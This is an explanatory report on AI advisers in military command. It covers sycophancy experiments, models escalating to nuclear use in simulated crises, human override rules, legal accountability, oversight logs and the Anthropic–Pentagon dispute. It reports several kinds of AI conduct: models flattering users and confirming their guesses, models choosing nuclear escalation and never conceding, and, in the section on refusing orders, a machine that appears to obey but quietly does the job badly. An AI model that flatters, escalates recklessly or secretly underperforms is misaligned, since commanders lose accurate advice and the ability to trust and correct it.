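None of these tests used military tasks. *Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) considers the military case, but only in theory. Kwik expects sycophancy to worsen commanders' existing biases at first and later to make whole organisations trust the software too much. He recommends training users as well as improving the models, because he thinks designers can never remove sycophancy completely.

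A sycophantic model could also hide the colonel's blanket override. If she told it her plans and it agreed each time, the log would show her always following its advice, even though she was deciding entirely on her own judgment, and the general would have no reason to ask questions.

### What agreement does to the person who hears it

Batista and Griffiths show that agreement can mislead even someone who reasons correctly from the evidence she receives. Suppose the colonel thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the enemy will cross the river in the north and a 40 percent chance that he will cross in the south. She tells the model that she expects the north, and it finds three reports that support her. Each would be twice as likely if she were right, so she updates her odds to

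60/40 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12,

or 92 percent. But the model would have looked for supporting reports whichever crossing she had named. She has learned nothing, and her chance of being right is still 60 percent.

In an experiment, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. Participants told a chatbot their guess, and it gave them another example that fitted the true rule.

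| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no special instructions | 5.9% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| At random, ignoring the guess | 29.5% |

Ordinary GPT-5.1 also raised people's confidence about as much as a chatbot that deliberately confirmed their guesses. Examples chosen to contradict people helped less than random ones, and the difference between contradicting and confirming examples could have been due to chance. A number puzzle is very different from a battle, but the result suggests that the colonel should ask the model for evidence before telling it what she thinks. That may help her more than asking it to argue with her afterwards.

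### Models in simulated nuclear crises

The best-known test of models in a military setting, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

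At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but in two of those cases the game's random accidents had escalated a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, mostly because it held back while its opponents escalated. In its eight games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six. Those games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

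The rules favoured escalation because the side that chose the more extreme action each turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model may have escalated simply because that was a way to win.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result from Payne's in their own game between two nuclear powers. When the models set their own aims, they avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side extra nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let the models describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, so they cannot say whether the aims or the format explains the difference.

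### What the games show about advice

No person could reject the choices Payne's models made, so the games do not show what a human leader would do after hearing a model's advice. Panda and Reddie similarly argue that such games provide data about models, not about the people who would fight a war. They suspect that models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy contains a lot about threats and resolve but little about how to accept defeat.

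The games suggest that a model's advice may depend on how the commander describes her aim. If she asks how to win by Friday, she may get a more aggressive plan than if she asks how to end the fighting. Her staff could ask both questions and compare the answers.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested advice more directly in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models to recommend what a country should do in 76 nuclear crises, with five possible answers ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

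Part of the gap between this and Payne's 95 percent is a matter of counting. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two choices each turn. If each of about 31 choices had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 percent.

The rest probably reflects the rules, the different models and the way each side responded to the other's escalation.

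Jensen and colleagues also asked each model every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and for 24 percent the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asks once may not realise that the same model could give another officer different advice.

The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had models advise a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent without risk of retaliation. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a nuclear strike in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five of the nine models usually chose to strike in any language. The prompt described an academic game and leaders who expected to win, so these rates don't predict real advice. But the military situation was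 the same in both languages, so a good adviser's recommendation should not have changed.

### Two staff war games

In *AI Command and Staff*, an article in Military Strategy Magazine, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Officers in the exercises used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an adviser, running in a system called Donovan. Scale AI makes Donovan and employs some of Jensen's co-authors.

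In one exercise, a team planning for the Pacific asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. About 30 minutes into the game the players noticed the problem, yet one still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. This looks like automation bias, and also like anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they hear.

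In the other exercise, army strategists wrote American policy for responding to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they were willing to reject its advice. But the person running the exercise noticed that none of them had mentioned Taiwan, which was also missing from Donovan's output.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models cannot reason about situations without precedent, but one exercise is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Both GPT-4o and the students missed Taiwan, which the scenario never mentioned, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o. The exercise is better evidence that a model may overlook the same things as its users if they supply all its information and never ask what they have left out.

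Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they had no matched team working without the model. Still, they sensibly want planners to think about a problem before consulting a model, and to see models fail in training before relying on them in operations.

### When several staffs ask the same model

A general would normally give more weight to a recommendation from four brigades than to the same recommendation from one, but the agreement may add very little evidence if all four staffs asked the same model. This could happen in the United States because the Pentagon's GenAI.mil suite gives its users Google's Gemini, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

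League and Dawson compare the problem to a butcher who rests his thumb on the scale. Weighing the steak a hundred times gives a very precise answer that is still too high. Suppose that every estimate from a model has the same shared error *b*, plus a random error with standard deviation *s*. The average of *n* estimates then has an expected squared error of

*b*² + *s*²/*n*.

If the model overestimates the enemy by 20 vehicles and the random error is 10, one staff's estimate will typically be off by about 22. Averaging ten staffs' estimates reduces the typical error only to about 20. The general would see ten similar numbers and might reasonably, but wrongly, think the count was reliable.

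League and Dawson saw an extreme case in their Napoleonic war games, where the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the situation in the game. The model was repeating history instead of analysing the game, so ten staffs who asked it for a forecast might all have predicted the invasion.

Consistency is a poor sign of good judgment. Gemini gave the most consistent answers to Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions and also recommended nuclear use most often. Disagreement between staffs can also mislead, because the same model often gives different answers to the same question.

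Using several models helps somewhat. On those crisis questions, 27 of the 28 pairs of models had significantly different patterns of answers, so a second model would expose some recommendations that depend on which model was used. But the study of model forecasts found that models from different companies also share many errors. A general would learn more if at least one staff worked out its answer without any model.

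### When subordinates hide bad news

A model that never flatters anyone can still give bad advice if people feed it false reports. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* notes that commanders struggle to get accurate data on both their own forces and the enemy's, and that deception can significantly distort the output of AI systems.

Small exaggerations add up as reports move up the chain of command. Suppose that a unit has 300 soldiers fit to fight, and that three levels of command each raise the figure by 10 percent to please the level above. The top headquarters will read

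300 × 1.1³ ≈ 399.

A model that is given only the last figure will plan for nearly 100 soldiers who do not exist. Its report may be clear and well argued, which could make the figure look more reliable, much as a familiar format made the false report about a Chinese ship look more reliable.

Golikov's dismissal of talk of a spring war in his March 1941 intelligence survey is a documented example of a subordinate distorting information. A model given only his survey would have had little basis for reaching a different conclusion. A model also given the agents' original reports and the counts of German divisions on the border might have detected the contradiction. But Golikov controlled many of those reports, so he could have decided which ones the model received.

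A language model that reads records from every level can compare thousands of routine entries that nobody wrote to impress a commander, which a staff officer who reads summaries can't do. If a battalion reports 400 soldiers but orders food for 300, the model can flag the difference. Frightened officers may learn to falsify the food orders too, though that would leave them with extra food to explain. A drone picture or a visit from an officer outside the chain of command would be harder for them to control.

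## Rules on who may overrule a machine and who answers for it

Most rules on military AI require a person to make the decision, but few specify how that person should treat a machine's advice. The colonel who has ignored her software for four months would comply with nearly all of these rules, because a person makes every decision in her brigade. An officer who approved every recommendation without reading it would also comply.

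### What the current rules require

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Santoro, a professor of management, points out in an essay for the Modern War Institute that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every use of force. It also does not specify whether people should exercise that judgment when they fire a weapon or when they design it. The directive governs weapons, so it largely does not cover software that only advises a brigade.

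The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is mainly about speed. It tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, and it orders work on AI agents for battle management. It covers how fast to adopt AI and what suppliers may forbid in much more depth than how a commander should weigh AI's advice.

More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. They agree to train personnel to understand a system's limits and to reduce automation bias. The declaration does not mention algorithm aversion and is not legally binding.

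At the United Nations, governments have concentrated on weapons that choose their own targets. Diplomats agreed on a document in September, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that a week of talks in Geneva in November ended with only a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The talks took place under a weapons convention that 128 countries have ratified, and any one of them can block a decision because it works by consensus. Support is broader in the General Assembly, where 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A General Assembly resolution of December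 2024 on military AI in general affirms that international law applies to it, but adds no rule about advice.

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed human control when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That wording might not cover a single air strike. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep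 humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Annett and Giordano (2026), two researchers at the US National Defense University, define meaningful involvement more strictly in *Losing the Loop*, as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces. They warn that ranking options with software can narrow a commander's thinking before she starts to deliberate, so a person who makes the final choice may still have had little influence on it. The colonel avoids that danger, but she never questions the software, so her ability to challenge it protects nobody.

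### The duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict is more helpful because it applies to an attack whatever tools the commander used. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. If they are in doubt about a building that normally has a civilian use, such as a school, they must presume that it is civilian. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions to verify targets.

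Many governments take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. A commander under fire can check less than one planning next week's strikes. Courts judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In a 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal described such a person as reasonably well informed and making reasonable use of the available information.

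The standard can protect a commander who was badly wrong. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated northern Norway because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They did not, and the destruction turned out to be unnecessary. An American military tribunal acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because the danger had looked real to him when he decided.

Suppose a colonel wants to shell a building that her software identifies as a clinic. No rule obliges her to believe the warning, which may be wrong, but it gives her a reason to check. If she has an hour and a drone could photograph the building in ten minutes, checking is feasible. If she fires without checking, she has probably breached the duty to verify, even if the building turns out to be an ammunition store.

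| What the software shows | What the colonel does | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that the building is a clinic | Fires at once, although she had time to check | Probably a breach |
| The same warning | Gets a new picture, sees rocket launchers and no sign of a clinic, and fires | Probably lawful, if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive |
| A recommendation to strike | Fires, knowing that the record behind it is seven years old | Probably a breach if newer information was within reach |
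| A recommendation to strike | Fires after reasonable checks that reveal nothing wrong | Probably lawful, even if the building was a clinic |
| A recommendation to strike | Declines | No breach of these rules |

She can therefore reject every recommendation to attack without breaking the rules that protect civilians, though she may lose the battle. A policy of ignoring every warning about civilians is much harder to defend legally, because she would be deciding in advance not to use information she has. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a wrongful strike was worse than a missed one.

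The protocol also requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. The quality of the advice depends on what the lawyers are shown. A lawyer who receives a target's name, coordinates and expected casualties may approve it without learning that the software had flagged the building or that the latest picture was old. Adding such warnings to the page the lawyer reads would take very little effort.

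### Who answers for a wrong recommendation

Following a machine's recommendation does not excuse a commander. International law accepts obedience to orders as a defence only in narrow circumstances, and never when the order was obviously unlawful. A commander cannot use this defence for following a machine's advice, because advisory software has no authority to give orders.

She might still escape criminal punishment because she made an honest mistake. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and an officer who sincerely believed that a clinic was a barracks had neither. But the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, so an officer who relied on a system she knew to be unreliable could be guilty under its standard. The UN's investigators described the Minab strike as reckless. Her country must answer for a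 breach by its armed forces even if no court convicts anyone.

Under the protocol, the general above her is also responsible for her breaches if he had information that should have alerted him to them and did not take feasible steps to prevent or punish them. If he has read the software's log and it shows the colonel ignoring repeated warnings about civilians, he will find it hard to claim later that he did not know.

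Santoro would hold more people accountable, including the engineers who design a system and the officials who buy it. He argues that armies already distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and could apply the same scale to an engineer who ignored a known fault or an official who skipped testing. This would cover decisions that affect thousands of strikes, but it would be difficult to do through criminal law because an engineer usually knows nothing about the particular attack. If everyone in a long chain is a little responsible, each may also feel that someone else will catch the error. Dismissal, compensation and loss of contracts may work better for people far from the battlefield, provided the commander stays fully responsible for what she could have checked.

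### Blame for overriding and for obeying

A commander also has to think about what her superiors and the public will say if she is wrong. The best evidence on this comes from other fields. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm. When an AI system had recommended the standard treatment, people judged the doctor less harshly for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, they did not judge the doctor less harshly for rejecting the advice than for accepting it.

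Drivers do not seem to get the same benefit from leaving things to a machine. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and colleagues, 2020) covers crashes in cars that a person and a computer controlled together, and its title states the main result. A commander who fails to correct a machine's mistake may therefore take most of the blame for it.

The closest military study is *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019). Participants read about a strike on a terrorist compound that might kill a child. They blamed a human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for carrying it out, but did not judge an AI or an autonomous drone in the same way. The researchers think that people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that had approved the strike. The finding concerns going against what superiors want, not against what software recommends.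 But if a general has told his officers to use the software, they may reasonably expect him to treat rejecting its advice as going against his wishes.

Unequal blame can change decisions. Suppose the colonel wants only to avoid blame. She expects blame *O* if she overrides the machine and is wrong, and blame *F* if she follows it and it is wrong. When they disagree, she will override only if

chance that she is right > *O*/(*O* + *F*).

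If the colonel's superiors blame her equally for a failed override and for following the machine when it is wrong, overriding reduces her expected blame only when she is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If they blame a failed override three times as much, that threshold rises to 75 percent. In the earlier calculation, she overrode only when she felt sure, and she was right in 9 of 13 disagreements, or 69 percent. Because this is below the new threshold, she would stop overriding altogether, and her total would fall from 85 correct answers in 100 to 80. If an army punishes only failed overrides, its officers will follow the machine even when they have good reason not to.

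### Who can stop a nuclear order

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The procedure includes a call with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the officer who commands the nuclear forces, but the president does not need their agreement. He proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon's command centre sends the order to the crews. If enemy missiles are on their way, this may all have to happen within minutes.

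No adviser can veto a president's order to launch nuclear weapons. Officers must refuse an unlawful order, and General Robert Kehler, a former commander of the nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that he would have done so. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know exactly. The president could dismiss an officer who refused and give the order to the next one. Rules requiring two people to act together at the launch controls prevent one rogue officer from launching, but they do not give them a say in whether the president's order is wise.

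In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him. It had a serious argument for discouraging such questions, since an enemy who thinks American crews might stop to debate an order has less reason to fear retaliation. But that argument is strongest when enemy missiles are already in the air. It does not justify letting a president who has days to decide use nuclear weapons first without a second person's consent.

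Congress has said more about the role of machines in nuclear decisions than about the role of presidents. In the defence act for 2025, it declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. An earlier bill to forbid launches by autonomous AI never became law. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who believed a false alarm and ordered a launch would satisfy all these statements, even after dismissing every warning that the alarm was false, because they guard only against a machine acting without a person.

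The defence bill for 2027 could extend the principle of human control to other weapons. In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A Senate committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, has asked Congress for more (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

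### Checks that armies could add

Annett and Giordano want required human checkpoints when a conflict is about to escalate, outputs that people can understand, and decision logs that others can audit. The table lists these and similar measures, and how people might protect themselves in response.

| Measure | Cost in time | Defensive response |
|---|---|---|
| Log every override and every acceptance | Almost none if the software does it | Officers follow the machine to keep their records clean |
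| Written reasons for important decisions | A few minutes each | Stock phrases |
| A second person's consent to irreversible acts | Minutes to hours | Each person relies on the other |
| Reports of errors and near misses | Some staff time afterwards | Units hide mistakes that could bring punishment |
| A responsible AI officer in each headquarters | One experienced officer's time | The officer forbids too much, or the commander stops thinking about the risk |

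A log should record when commanders accept the software's advice as well as when they override it, because a record of overrides alone makes every override look suspicious. If the colonel's general saw only her failed overrides, he could not know how often following the software would also have failed. The log also has to show what the software displayed at the time, since a later version may give different advice. Enemy intelligence could use the log to learn how American commanders think, so access needs strict limits.

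Written reasons are worth the time only for decisions that matter. If a brigade makes 60 decisions a day with the software's help and each reason takes two minutes to write, the writing takes two hours a day. A better rule would require a sentence or two when an officer rejects a warning about civilians, or accepts a recommendation to strike despite a flag on the data. The explanation is useful if it records information the officer had and the software lacked. An officer who cannot think of anything to write has reason to reconsider while the decision can still be changed.

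Requiring a second officer's consent is the strongest of these checks. Suppose one officer would approve 10 percent of the bad strikes put before her and 95 percent of the good ones, and a second officer judges equally well and independently. If both must approve, only 1 percent of the bad strikes go ahead, but so do only about 90 percent of the good ones. The benefit shrinks if both officers rely on the same database, and disappears if the second always defers to the first. The second officer should therefore record his view before he sees hers, and should not depend on her for promotion.

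For planned strikes, the delay is smaller than it may sound, because several teams can review different targets at once. A crew with a minute to decide whether an aircraft is attacking could not wait for a second opinion, but someone could review the crew's rules beforehand.

Santoro thinks the moment of firing is the worst time to rely on human judgment. He imagines soldiers who have heard that a threat may come in a white van and then see one. He argues that if they judge the van by its movements and timing, designers could in principle build the same clues into a model, which would not be tired or afraid. In his view, commanders and lawyers should decide beforehand how much risk to civilians is acceptable, and operators should watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong.

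His argument is persuasive when the operator has no information beyond what is in the system. It would have applied to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003. But Petrov had a second source of information, and a soldier who has just seen children climb out of the van knows something no designer could have programmed in. Designers can also be wrong, as they were when they gave Patriot too broad a description of an enemy missile, and their mistake is then repeated in every battery. Careful design reduces the number of overrides an army needs, but a person should still be able to stop a particular attack.

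Reports of near misses help designers find such mistakes, and civil aviation has shown how to encourage those reports. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own errors in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly. A military version could give the same protection to an analyst who admits that a chatbot misled her, but not to someone who hides an error or ignores a warning on purpose. Officers whose careers depend on the system's success should not run it.

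A responsible AI officer could receive those reports, track each tool's accuracy and suspend a tool that has stopped working. The colonel could ask this officer how often her software had been right. The officer would need a superior outside her chain of command, or she could ignore him as easily as she ignores the screen. He would be one more person to blame when something went wrong, so he might ban useful tools to protect himself unless his record also counted what was lost by banning them.

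Logs of both kinds and protected error reports seem worth adopting first, because they add little work or delay at the moment of decision. Requiring a second person's consent suits planned strikes and any first use of nuclear weapons, where there is time to get it and nobody can undo a mistake.

### Whether a machine should refuse an unlawful order

Soldiers have a duty to refuse an obviously unlawful order. Machines have no such duty and cannot be court-martialed for obeying, but there is a good case for designing them to refuse some orders. A leader who wants to commit a massacre has always needed many people to carry it out, some of whom might refuse. If one officer can direct a thousand armed drones, that obstacle is gone unless the drones can refuse too. Unlike Stalin's officers, a machine would also not be afraid of the leader.

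The main difficulty with letting machines refuse unlawful orders is that machines make mistakes and nearly all orders are lawful. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and a machine refuses 99 percent of unlawful orders and 1 percent of lawful ones. Out of a million orders, it would rightly refuse 99 and wrongly refuse 9,999. Only about one refusal in a hundred would be correct. An enemy could make this worse by placing false signs of civilians around its tanks to make the machine stop defending its own side.

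These numbers are a reason not to build in a refusal that nobody can override, but they are compatible with one that sends the order to a person. The machine could decline, give its reason and pass the order to a lawyer or a second commander, who could approve it and would then answer for it. A block that nobody could override would do little harm if it covered only orders that no lawful purpose could explain, such as killing prisoners. Commanders most need to rule out a machine that appears to obey but quietly does the job badly, because they would go on relying on it.

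### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude, fought over whether a supplier may forbid uses that the law allows. Anthropic's contracts let the military use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on 26 February, according to the court's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The war with Iran, in which American forces used Claude, began two days later.

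Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to do either, but that a company should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. In the Pentagon's favor, voters can remove a president who misuses AI, and nobody elected Anthropic. But the law sets few limits on autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" allows a great deal, and a company can normally refuse to sell its product for a purpose it considers unsafe.

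The Pentagon could have just bought another model. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own agreement hours after the government acted against Anthropic. But on 3 March Hegseth also formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

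In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. She found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her order allows the Pentagon to stop using Claude but bars it from telling its contractors to avoid unrelated business with Anthropic.

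On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). That concern is fair for a tool that might refuse mid-battle. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, wrote that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her distinction matters for machine refusal in general, because commanders can plan around limits they know about. If the government treats open limits like hidden sabotage, suppliers have less reason to be open.

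Neither ruling decides whether a model should refuse an unlawful order. Both sides accepted that the military must obey the law, but disagreed about who could set limits beyond what the law requires.

By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). By 20 November the full court had not said whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s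 Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.
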